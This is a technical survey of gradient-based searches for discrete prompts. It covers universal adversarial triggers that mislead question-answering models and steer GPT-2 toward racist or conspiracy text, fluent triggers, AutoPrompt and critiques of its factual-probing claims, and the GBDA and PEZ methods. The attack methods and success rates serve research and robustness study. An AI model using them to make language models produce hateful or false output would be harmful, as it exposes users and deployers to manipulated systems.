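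To improve transfer, Wallace and colleagues trained a second BiDAF model from a different random start and averaged gradients over both models as well as over inputs. For "why" questions, the search returned the same trigger. For the other question types, the new triggers did better in seven of nine combinations of question type and unseen model. The biggest gain was on "where" questions for the ELMo version, with the success rate rising from 5.9% to 30.7%. The new triggers did worse on the original BiDAF model, where the success rate for "who" questions fell from 48.3% to 34.4%.

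The paper's abstract reports a 72% success rate for "why" questions, compared with 31.6% on BiDAF. Wallace and colleagues reached the higher figure by removing words from the trigger one at a time and checking the effect on the ELMo version. The shorter trigger worked better on that version, but removing any word made it worse on BiDAF, so some of the original words had helped only against BiDAF, the model used in the search. This process required repeated access to the answers of the model under attack, so the 72% is not a pure transfer result.

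Word associations only partly explain why these triggers worked. "Because" has the highest PMI of all words near the answers to "why" questions, and it appears in the trigger for those questions. But when Wallace and colleagues built 20 triggers from high-PMI words without a gradient search, the best did only slightly better than the planted answer alone.

A better explanation is that the models look for text that fits the type of question. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, BiDAF chose the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". With other names, dates, places or reasons as the planted answer, the same triggers still succeeded between 41% and 49% of the time.

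Word order mattered most for "why" questions, where shuffling the words surrounding the answer lowered the success rate from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. For "where" questions, the success rate of the trigger from the two-model search fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

### Steering what GPT-2 writes

Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that would make GPT-2 more likely to write racist statements, using examples of such statements as targets. They aimed for a kind of content rather than an exact output because a text generator has no short list of labels to choose from, and no single sentence naturally continues every user's text. At first, they averaged the loss over targets and user inputs, using tweets for both. They later found that 30 handwritten targets with no user input gave similar results.

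For one target text y and input t, the paper gives the loss as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid t_{adv}, t, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\big)$$

where p is the probability of the next target token. Like the negative logarithm used earlier for a target string, this loss falls as the target becomes more probable, but it weights the tokens differently. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers this loss by only about 0.01, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers it by about 0.11. With the negative logarithm, the decreases are about 0.69 and 0.01. The formula in the paper therefore favours target tokens that are already likely.

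The search on the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) returned a trigger of six tokens that make no sense together, although one names an ethnic group. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 texts from this trigger and judged 63% of them explicitly racist. When the prompt was only the group's name, the share was 2%, so most of the effect came from adding the other tokens. The same trigger produced explicitly racist text in 58% of 100 samples from a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, which the search had not used.

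Wallace and colleagues call such labels highly subjective, and the shares they give for the four categories of text from the smaller model add up to 110%. An error of that size is too small to explain the difference between 63% and 2%. More importantly, they counted only texts generated from the trigger alone. They show a few examples with a user's words after the trigger, but do not measure how often the trigger works in that case.

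In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, Heidenreich and Williams (2021) repeated the GPT-2 search with other targets. They chose four topics (a flat Earth, vaccine safety, climate change and a political conspiracy theory) and wrote target statements for and against each. For each topic they ran the search with supporting, opposing and mixed statements, collected 50 triggers each time and generated 20 texts per trigger.

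The average share of texts that stayed on topic ranged from 6% for triggers based on statements against a flat Earth to 88% for those based on statements in favour of vaccines. The best trigger in each group succeeded between 50% and 100% of the time, but picking the best of 50 triggers using only 20 texts for each inflates these figures. Controlling the opinion was harder than controlling the topic. Vaccine triggers tended to produce text against vaccines, and climate triggers tended to produce text affirming human-caused warming, even when the target statements argued the opposite.

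### Can people spot a trigger?

Most of these triggers are gibberish, so a reader or a simple filter could catch them. Song and colleagues noted that the words in one of Wallace and colleagues' sentiment triggers appeared an average of 14 times in the training data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. A filter for rare words would probably catch that trigger.

Song and colleagues responded by searching for triggers that read like English. They used a text generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. Their program adjusts the vector along the gradient to raise the classifier's loss, but keeps it within a fixed distance of its starting point, because larger changes tend to produce garbled text. It repeats this from 256 starting points and picks a phrase that fools the classifier and has a high probability under GPT-2.

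The resulting eight-word phrases lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0% and on negative reviews from 82.6% to 8.6%. Triggers from Wallace and colleagues' method lowered it further, to 15.5% and 2.9%. When people compared the triggers alone, they judged the new ones more natural 78% of the time and the old ones 11%. When people saw whole texts, they rated 44% of those with the new triggers as natural, compared with 23% for the old triggers and 83% for unaltered texts.

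A later paper by Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, adds little. They kept only triggers with common grammatical patterns and used GPT-2 to favour more fluent ones. They posted the paper in May 2026, but it is probably an older student project, since it names no publication venue, thanks a project mentor and cites nothing later than 2021. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, they allowed words that openly express a sentiment. Their triggers for positive reviews were strings of insults, which change what a review says about the film. Without the added filters, random words chosen by their effect on the model lowered accuracy to 11.3%, almost as far as the gradient search, which lowered it to 8.6%.

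### When the prediction is no longer wrong

A trigger can also change the correct label, even though it leaves the original text intact. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, tested one-word triggers on a model that compares a claim with evidence and labels the claim supported, refuted or undecided. They measured the model's performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels.

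The ten best triggers for turning "supported" into "refuted" lowered the model's score on supported claims from 0.938 to an average of 0.060. Many of the strongest triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere". These can make a true claim false, in which case "refuted" may be the right answer.

Atanasova and colleagues then added a second HotFlip estimate to the ranking, for a loss that rises as the claims with and without the trigger become less similar, as measured by a separate model. Negations among the 18 top triggers for all label changes fell from eight to one. With the new triggers, the score on supported claims fell only to 0.702. Much of the original effect probably came from triggers that changed the claims' meaning, although the second loss may also have excluded some triggers that caused real errors.

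The same doubt applies to "nobody" in the SNLI experiments, since it can turn a true hypothesis into a false one. The doubt is much weaker for "championship", which doesn't negate anything but still lowered accuracy on entailment pairs to below 1% for all three models.

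## Searching for prompts that reveal what a model knows: AutoPrompt

Wallace and colleagues looked for triggers that make a model wrong on as many inputs as possible. In October 2020, Shin and colleagues, including Wallace, used nearly the same search for the opposite purpose. Their program, AutoPrompt, searches for a trigger that makes a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words, answer correctly on as many inputs as possible. They took the resulting accuracy as evidence of what the model had learned in training.

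### Questions with a blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, had already turned facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences for a test called LAMA. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. They wrote a template for each relation, and a program fills in the subject, as in "Dante was born in ___". If the model gives "Florence" a higher probability than any other word, the fact counts as known. The part of LAMA that most later studies use has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, and every answer is a single token.

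The usual alternative to prompting was to train a small classifier on the model's internal vectors, but a high score may only mean that the classifier has learned the task. A prompt adds no parameters to the model, so Shin and colleagues considered its accuracy a lower bound on the model's knowledge. This argument holds for a prompt that someone writes without looking at the data. But AutoPrompt needs labelled examples for its search, and later criticism mostly concerns what the prompt picks up from them.

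A template sets the order of the input, the trigger tokens and the blank. For film reviews, the order is review, trigger, blank. The best trigger for RoBERTa gave prompts like "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___". For prompts that test factual knowledge, the subject comes first, and each relation has its own trigger.

The word in the blank is itself the answer to a factual question, but a sentiment label can correspond to many words. AutoPrompt adds up their probabilities:

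$$p(y \mid x_{prompt}) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid x_{prompt})$$

Here y is a label, 𝒱_y is the set of words that stand for it, and x_prompt is the whole prompt. Suppose three positive words get probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, and three negative ones get 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01. The predicted label is "positive" because the positive words total 0.09 and the negative ones 0.07, even though the most probable single word is negative.

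The program also chooses these words. It first trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector the model computes at the blank. The model scores each word by multiplying that vector by the word's output embedding, so a word whose output embedding resembles the classifier's weights for a label probably goes with that label. The program therefore runs the classifier on the output embeddings and keeps the highest-scoring words for each label. For RoBERTa, this produced "marvelous" and "philanthrop" for positive reviews, and "worse" and "incompetence" for negative ones.

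### One step of the search

Every trigger position starts with the model's placeholder for a missing word. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It takes one trigger position and computes the gradient there on a batch of labelled examples.
2. It ranks the vocabulary by the first-order estimate and keeps the k best tokens as a shortlist.
3. It puts each shortlisted token into the prompt, runs the model on a second batch, and keeps the token that gives the correct labels the highest probability.
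4. It measures the new prompt on development data, a set of examples that it uses for neither of the two batches.

At the end it returns the prompt that did best on the development data at any point in the search. The formula for the shortlist is

$$\mathcal{V}_{cand} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\;\big[\,e(w)\cdot \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{prompt})\,\big]$$

where e(w) is the embedding of token w and the gradient is the one at the chosen position. This is HotFlip's estimate without the term for the old token, which makes no difference within one position.

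Each step takes one forward and one backward pass to make the shortlist, plus k forward passes to test its tokens exactly, each on a whole batch. Shin and colleagues tried shortlists of 10 and 100 tokens for film reviews. Trying all their combinations of shortlist size, trigger length and number of label words took two days on eight graphics cards.

In the four-token example, d and c have the highest estimates, so they form the shortlist if k = 2. When tested exactly, d changes the score by −3 and c by +1, so the search picks c, the best token of the four. HotFlip would have picked d. The gradient estimates are still inaccurate, but that now matters only if it keeps every good token off the shortlist.

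Shin and colleagues describe AutoPrompt's search as a variant of the 2019 trigger search by Wallace and colleagues, which already tested a shortlist of tokens exactly, within a beam search. AutoPrompt drops the beam and computes a new gradient for every swap, whereas Wallace and colleagues computed one gradient per pass over the whole trigger. AutoPrompt also tests the shortlisted tokens on different examples from those that produced the shortlist, so a token that suits only the first batch is less likely to be chosen. Shin and colleagues report no comparison of the two searches, so it is unclear how much these changes helped.

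### Sentiment, facts and altered facts

Shin and colleagues compared AutoPrompt with a prompt they wrote themselves, "this movie was ___", on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. Their prompt used "fantastic" and "terrible" as the label words.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Manual prompt | 63.2% | 85.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Simple classifier on the model's internal vectors | 83.4% | 88.8% |
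| Fine-tuning (further training of the whole model) | 93.5% | 96.7% |

Some of AutoPrompt's gain over the manual prompt may come from its label words rather than its trigger. AutoPrompt could use up to five words per label, while the manual prompt used one. Going from one word to three raised AutoPrompt's accuracy by about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. The increase for RoBERTa is larger than AutoPrompt's entire lead over the manual prompt on that model. The length of the trigger made little difference.

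AutoPrompt also did fairly well on natural language inference. On a dataset with equal numbers of entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs, it reached 69.3% with RoBERTa and 55.4% with BERT, compared with 84.0% for a fine-tuned BERT. It was most precise on contradictions, for which it had chosen label words such as "nobody" and "nor". "Nobody" also made Wallace and colleagues' models predict contradiction. On two other datasets, one about paraphrases and one about entailment, neither manual prompts nor AutoPrompt did considerably better than chance.

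For LAMA, Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 other facts per relation as training data for the search. They barred proper nouns and all answers in the training data from the trigger, so that the search could not write a common answer into the prompt. With seven trigger tokens, BERT got 43.34% of the test facts right, compared with 31.10% with the manual templates and 34.10% with the best single prompts that Jiang and colleagues had mined from text or made by paraphrasing. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than people had thought.

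They then put a sentence stating the fact in front of the prompt, which turned the task into relation extraction (reading a fact from a text). BERT with AutoPrompt scored 90.73%, far above the 57.95% of an older model trained for this task. To check whether BERT was using the sentence, they replaced the answer in it with a random one, such as changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and ran the search again on the altered data. BERT's accuracy fell to 56.43%, while the older model's stayed about the same, at 58.81%. Much of BERT's advantage therefore came from facts it could supply without the sentence. BERT still did much better with AutoPrompt than with the manual templates, which scored 28.02% on the altered sentences.

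### Recall or guesswork?

Six months later, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) raised the main objection in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showing that the training facts help considerably in predicting the test facts. Shin and colleagues had kept the test facts out of the training data, on the common assumption that knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's. In the training data, 72% of the subjects in the "continent" relation are in Antarctica, and 60% of the people in the "native language" relation speak French. Without any language model, a program that always gives the most common training answer for a relation gets 17.3% of LAMA right, and a simple classifier that links words in the subject's name to answers gets 24.6%. For instance, the classifier learns that an organization with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

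A prompt can exploit the same regularities. When Zhong and colleagues replaced BERT's embeddings with random ones, which removes what the model has learned about individual words, AutoPrompt still got 57.5% of the continent facts right, all of them by answering "Antarctica". With all of BERT's weights random, it got nothing right. That doesn't show that AutoPrompt relies only on what the model knows, because a network of random weights may just be too hard to search. Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, which adjusts free vectors instead of choosing tokens, scored 19.9% on a slightly smaller test set with such a network, even though the network had learned no facts from text.

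For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts made the real BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of these relations was the position an athlete plays, which Shin and colleagues had cited as an example where AutoPrompt does especially well because a good question is hard to phrase. The manual template scored 0.5% on this relation. The released AutoPrompt prompt scored 41.7% by steering BERT to "midfielder", which was the right answer for the same share of the test facts. AutoPrompt bans answer words from the trigger, but related words like "defensive" were enough to steer BERT to that answer.

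Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts to see how much of the overall gain came from guesswork. They used three models trained on the training facts: the name-based classifier, a BERT that started with random embeddings, and a BERT that started with random weights. A fact is easy if at least one of these models can predict it, and hard otherwise.

| Prompts | All facts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
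|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Manual and paraphrased | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the manual templates by 26.7 points on the easy facts and by 2.4 on the hard ones. Weighted by group size, about five sixths of its lead comes from facts that a program can guess. This doesn't prove that BERT guessed all of them, since it may well know some. Some of the hard facts may also be guessable, because the three models may have missed some patterns. But the two relations in which every subject has its own answer, "capital" and "capital of", also suggest that AutoPrompt's lead depends on guessable facts. Guessing the most common answer gets 0.2% there, and the manual templates beat AutoPrompt by 68% to 58%.

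An optimized prompt can even miss facts that a manual prompt recovers. When the task is to name the instrument a musician plays, AutoPrompt's prompt mostly produces "piano". It gets 87.7% of the easy facts but only 0.8% of the hard ones, compared with 7.5% for the manual template.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, found that manual prompts have the problem too. They built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which has the same relations as LAMA but makes each answer equally common within a relation. The five most frequent answers per relation cover only 7.8% of its facts on average, but the five most frequent predictions of BERT-large with the manual templates covered 52% of its predictions. The model's accuracy on WIKI-UNI was 16.47%, down from 30.36% on LAMA, though some of this drop may be due to rarer answers. They also hid the subject, so that a prompt about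 a birthplace, for example, no longer named a person. In more than half of the relations, the model's answers without a subject correlated strongly with its answers when the subject was included.

In their oddest case, the task was to predict where a person worked. A mined prompt about where the person was born scored 40.25%, while a prompt about where they used to work scored 11.01%. The birthplace prompt did better because its usual answers matched the test data more closely.

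In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for AutoPrompt. They let BERT choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities. They also measured how often the answer that the prompt favours when the subject is hidden would be correct if it were given every time.

| Prompts | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | LAMA, subject hidden | WIKI-UNI, subject hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
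| Manual | 37.1% | 20.0% | 5.23% | 1.05% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 38.1% | 19.7% | 6.36% | 1.7% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 20.6% | 13.52% | 1.71% |

AutoPrompt's lead over the manual templates shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.6 when the answers are evenly spread. Xu and colleagues then corrected for the bias by subtracting the model's final vector for the prompt without a subject from its final vector for the full prompt. The correction changed BERT's answer for the developer of iChat from Intel to Apple. It also brought the manual templates to about the same performance as AutoPrompt or better.

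### What remains of the lower bound

Therefore, 43.34% is not a lower bound on the share of LAMA facts that BERT has stored. The original claim still partly holds, since AutoPrompt keeps a small lead on the hard facts, and in some relations the lead is large because the manual template was bad. For citizenship, accuracy on the hard facts was 0% with the manual template, "is ___ citizen", probably because it calls for "Danish" rather than "Denmark". Accuracy was 43.1% with AutoPrompt, but most of that gain was possible without gradient-based search, since a paraphrase of the template, "is a citizen of ___", reached 31.9%.

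The sentiment and inference results are also more convincing than the factual ones. On the balanced inference data, always giving the same label would score 33.3%, so label frequencies cannot explain RoBERTa's 69.3%. The trigger is the same for every pair of sentences, so the model has to use the sentences themselves to tell the pairs apart. But Zhong and colleagues ran their controls only on facts, and the label words come from a classifier trained on labelled data.

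Later studies stopped treating one prompt per relation as a measure of knowledge. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested facts with many differently worded prompts and found that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. A single prompt can therefore underestimate a model's knowledge as well as overestimate it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it, which LAMA had measured together. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, such as when completing the source text that states it. It knows the fact only if it can recall it in either direction, regardless of how the question is worded. One successful AutoPrompt prompt is at most evidence of encoding, and only if the search did not supply the answer.

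A cleaner control is to remove chosen facts from the training data, as *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) does to study how facts carry over between languages. It still lists prompt bias among the reasons a correct answer may not mean that a model has stored the fact. The question is now somewhat less urgent in practice. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, call the use of optimized prompts for extracting knowledge "somewhat obsolete", because newer models respond well to ordinary questions.

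### The same prompt on another model

If a trigger worked by expressing the relation more clearly, it should also help other models. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, ran AutoPrompt on 15 models and tested the prompts from each model on all the others. They used five trigger tokens and only the LAMA facts whose answers are in every model's vocabulary.

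The table gives some of the results. T5 is a model that reads one text and writes another. In the last column, BERT-base proposed the shortlist and T5-large did the exact testing.

| Model tested | Prompts from the same model | Prompts from BERT-base | Prompts from BERT-base and T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50.09% | 50.09% | 41.13% |
| BERT-large | 49.52% | 47.01% | 40.51% |
| RoBERTa-large | 44.12% | 37.79% | 38.63% |
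| T5-large | 42.00% | 32.32% | 44.51% |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 11.36% | 4.70% | 10.19% |
| Average of all 15 models | 32.62% | 26.87% | 29.48% |

Prompts transferred well between two sizes of BERT but less well between different kinds of model. BERT-base's prompts averaged 26.87%, compared with 22.00% for the manual templates. However, always giving each relation's most common answer would score 26.91% on these facts, and a prompt that favours common answers may keep doing so on another model. Rakotonirina and colleagues did not separate this effect from real transfer. A similar doubt applies to an example in *Unnatural language processing* (2023), in which a nearly gibberish AutoPrompt trigger beat "belongs to the continent of" on OPT-1.3b, but one of the trigger's words was "Antarctica".

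When one model proposes tokens and another tests them, each token has to suit both. This helped with BERT-base and T5-large, and T5-large did better with the shared prompts than with its own. The result depended heavily on the pair. When T5-large proposed tokens and a GPT-2 model tested them, the average was only 15.98%, worse than with T5-large's prompts alone.

The order of the tokens in a trigger matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled them, BERT-base's prompts kept only 23% of their accuracy, and deleting the last token hurt more than deleting any other. Prompts from BERT-base and T5-large together contained more real English words than those from BERT-base alone and were less sensitive to order. But prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2 had even more real words and transferred hardly better than BERT-base's own, so more real words are not enough to make prompts transfer well.

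AutoPrompt did worst on GPT-2, which generates text from left to right like the later chat models. It scored between 11% and 19% on all four sizes of GPT-2, lower than always giving the most common answer would have scored, and on the two largest it did worse than the manual templates. OptiPrompt's free vectors scored between 38% and 48% on the same models. The embedding space therefore contained inputs that produced the right answers, but there may be no sequence of real tokens that would have worked as well.

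## Optimizing in continuous space: GBDA and PEZ

Free vectors like OptiPrompt's are easier to optimize than tokens because gradient descent can move them by small amounts. GBDA and PEZ use this advantage but still return real text. GBDA (Guo et al., April 2021) adjusts the probability of every token at every position, then samples texts from these probabilities. PEZ (Wen et al., February 2023) adjusts a soft prompt (a sequence of free vectors) but computes every gradient at the nearest real tokens.

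### A score for every token

GBDA changes an existing text so that a classifier mislabels it. For a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it keeps an n × V matrix Θ that holds a score for every token at every position. It applies a softmax to each row to get probabilities, then samples one token per position from them.

The scores of the original tokens start at 12 or 15, and all other scores start at 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 76%, and a score of 15 about 98%. The first draws therefore resemble the original text, and gradient descent gradually moves probability to tokens that mislead the classifier.

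The goal is a low average loss over the texts that the program draws. However, a random draw has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a score either leaves the drawn token the same or replaces it with another. Running the classifier on the average embedding, with each token weighted by its probability, avoids the draw but can be misleading. In the four-token example, a probability of 2/3 for a and 1/3 for d gives an average embedding of 1, the same as that of c, which has the highest possible score, 2. But a real draw gives either a, which scores 1, or d, which scores −2, so the average score over draws is 0.

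### Random draws with a gradient

Guo and colleagues solved this with the Gumbel-softmax, which *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced and Maddison and colleagues discovered independently. The method starts from another way of drawing a token, which is to add a separate random number g to every score and pick the token with the highest total. If each g equals −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, the probability of picking each token is exactly its softmax probability.

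All the randomness is now in g, which does not depend on the scores. Picking the highest total still has no useful gradient, so the Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with another softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

The result is the weight of token j at position i in one draw. The model runs on the average of the token embeddings under these weights. The temperature T controls how close the weights are to a one-hot vector. If three tokens have totals of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are as follows.

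| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

At a low temperature, the model's input is nearly a real token. With the earlier probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, most draws land near a or d, so the average score is near the true value of 0. However, the gradients vary a lot from draw to draw. High temperatures give steadier gradients, but these are computed at mixtures that no text can produce. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero.

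They also describe a straight-through variant, which runs the model on only the highest-weighted token and uses the gradient of the soft weights in place of the gradient of the discrete choice. PEZ similarly runs the model on real tokens while adjusting continuous embeddings.

### Keeping the text fluent and its meaning intact

Since the whole calculation has a gradient, GBDA can add penalties to the loss instead of banning particular swaps, as HotFlip had to. The full loss is

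$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}\big[\ell(e(\tilde{\pi}), y; h)\big] + \lambda_{lm}\,\mathrm{NLL}_g(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{sim}\,\rho_g(x, \tilde{\pi})$$

The first term, ℓ, measures how far the classifier h is from making a mistake. It is the score for the correct label y minus the highest score for a wrong label, plus a margin of 3, 5 or 10, with any negative result set to 0. Once a wrong label leads by the margin, ℓ is 0 and only the penalties contribute to the loss.

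NLL is the negative log-probability of the new text under a language model g, so it penalizes text that reads badly. The last term, 1 minus BERTScore, penalizes differences in meaning between the original text x and the new one. BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model computes for tokens in context. It matches each original token with the most similar token in the new text and averages the similarities, giving more weight to rare tokens. The two λs set the strength of the penalties.

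The search takes 100 gradient steps with 10 draws each. The program then draws up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one that the classifier mislabels. It has to test real texts because a low loss on mixtures does not guarantee that any particular text works. As in the trigger search, the tokenizer may split the typed text into different tokens from those the search chose. This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues measured all their results after tokenizing the texts again.

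### What GBDA did to text classifiers

Guo and colleagues attacked classifiers built on GPT-2, XLM and BERT, using 1,000 test texts per task. The table shows each classifier's accuracy before and after the attack.

| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| DBPedia (article topics) | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
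| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

On natural language inference, accuracy after the attack was between 1.3% and 13.5%. Each attack took about 20 seconds per text.

For comparison, BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to generate replacement words and queries the classifier to choose among them, reduced the BERT classifier's accuracy to 10.6% on AG News. But BERT-Attack doesn't need the classifier's weights, so this comparison favours GBDA. A fairer test ran GBDA's search on the GPT-2 classifier and tried up to 1,000 of the resulting texts on the BERT classifier. Accuracy fell to 8.8% on AG News with 107 queries per text, compared with 213 for BERT-Attack. On IMDB it fell to 8.5% with 116 queries, while BERT-Attack reached 11.4% with 454. These counts exclude GBDA's computation on GPT-2. But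 in this setting GBDA needs only the label from the classifier under attack, while BERT-Attack needs its probabilities.

The same probabilities also lowered the IMDB accuracy of classifiers built on ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet to between 12.1% and 17.4%. A weaker penalty on changes of meaning made the texts transfer with fewer queries but also allowed larger changes.

It is less clear how many of the classifiers' new answers were wrong. Guo and colleagues used an automatic sentence-similarity score to measure how well the edits preserved meaning. The score was above 0.8 in most cases when the search had access to the classifier, but only 0.69 for the AG News texts that transferred to BERT. Some of their examples are doubtful. In one inference pair, the premise is that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these exist, and the hypothesis is that there is "no" assigned maximum.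 GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the classifier's answer went from contradiction to entailment, which looks right. In a news item, "personal computers" became "personal consumers" and the label changed from science to business, which is a more reasonable label for the edited text than for the original.

Guo and colleagues name two limits of GBDA. It can only replace tokens, because inserting or deleting one would shift all the later rows of Θ. Θ is also very large. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a 50-token text needs 2.5 million scores, although changing a few tokens is usually enough. A third weakness is that GBDA draws the token at each position independently. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both work, probabilities that allow both will also produce "New Angeles". This problem disappears only when the search settles on one token per position.

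### Rounding too late or too often

A soft prompt is simpler than GBDA's matrix because it needs only one vector per position. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 Large classified film reviews with 93.35% accuracy when a ten-vector soft prompt came before the review, about 5 percentage points higher than with the best ten-token prompt they found. Converting a soft prompt back to tokens is difficult because rounding the trained vectors greatly lowers performance, as Khashabi and colleagues showed in 2021.

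The opposite approach is to project after every step:

$$P \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_E\big[P - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(P)\big]$$

P is the prompt, η is the step size and Proj_E replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding. Wallace and colleagues tried this rule with small steps in 2019 but settled on HotFlip's estimate, which converged faster.

*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han et al., 2022) presents FluentPrompt, which also projects after every step. It adds random noise at each step, with less noise as the search goes on, and a small penalty for text that is unlikely under the language model. In tests on GPT-2 Large, the noise made the prompts more varied but not more accurate overall. The penalty raised accuracy on product reviews from 75.3% to 86.4% and on film reviews from 87.6% to 88.9%.

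Some of the resulting prompts are readable. One five-token prompt for film reviews, which names the director Kubrick and his film "The Shining", reached 87.5% and had a perplexity of 13. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is, so lower values mean more natural text. Such a low value was not typical. With the penalty weight that worked best, Shi and colleagues report an average log-perplexity of 9.86 for ten-token film prompts, or a perplexity of about 19,000.

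### How PEZ keeps small steps

PEZ keeps the soft prompt between steps instead of overwriting it with real tokens. Each step of the search has three parts:

1. The program projects the soft prompt P to the nearest real tokens, P′, but does not discard P.
2. It runs the model on P′ and computes the gradient there.
3. It applies that gradient to P.

In symbols, with step size γ:

$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(P')$$

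After the last step, the program projects once more to get the hard prompt. The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and +1. Rounding the weights after each update can erase small changes. In 2015, Courbariaux and colleagues therefore kept a continuous copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until the rounded value changes.

In the four-token example, the search starts at token a and raises the score with a step size of 0.1. The slope at a is 2, so the first step moves the value from 0 to 0.2. This is closer to a, at 0, than to b, at 0.5, so a search that projects after every step returns to a and repeats the same step forever. But PEZ keeps the value 0.2 and continues from there.

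| Step | Soft value | Nearest token | Slope at that token | New soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | a | 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | b | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | b | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | b | 1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 | b | 1 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.8 | c | 0 | 0.8 |

At c the slope is 0, so PEZ stops at the best token.

Projecting after every step can also find c if the steps are larger. The search gets stuck at b with step sizes between 0.125 and 0.25, reaches c with step sizes between 0.25 and 1, and jumps to d and then alternates between a and d with step sizes above 1. Wen and colleagues observed this sensitivity to step size. They used step sizes of 1, 3 and 10 for the methods that project after every step, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for PEZ.

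The projection is also closely related to HotFlip's estimate. Suppose the search started at token a and G is the sum of all the gradients so far. With plain gradient steps, the soft vector is e(a) − γG, and the token b nearest to it is the one that minimizes

$$\big(e(b) - e(a)\big)\cdot G \;+\; \frac{\lVert e(b) - e(a)\rVert^2}{2\gamma}$$

The first term is HotFlip's estimate with accumulated gradients, and the second penalizes distant tokens. HotFlip has no such penalty, which is why it chose d. As gradients accumulate in PEZ, the first term grows and PEZ can choose more distant tokens. When a search projects after every step, G contains only one gradient, and the token never changes if that gradient is too small to outweigh the penalty.

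### What changes in many dimensions

The example makes PEZ look better than it would with real embeddings, because the example's embeddings lie on a line. A value that moves up from a has to pass b and then c, and it is never far from a token on the way. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and even 50,000 tokens are sparse in such a space, so most directions don't lead to a token.

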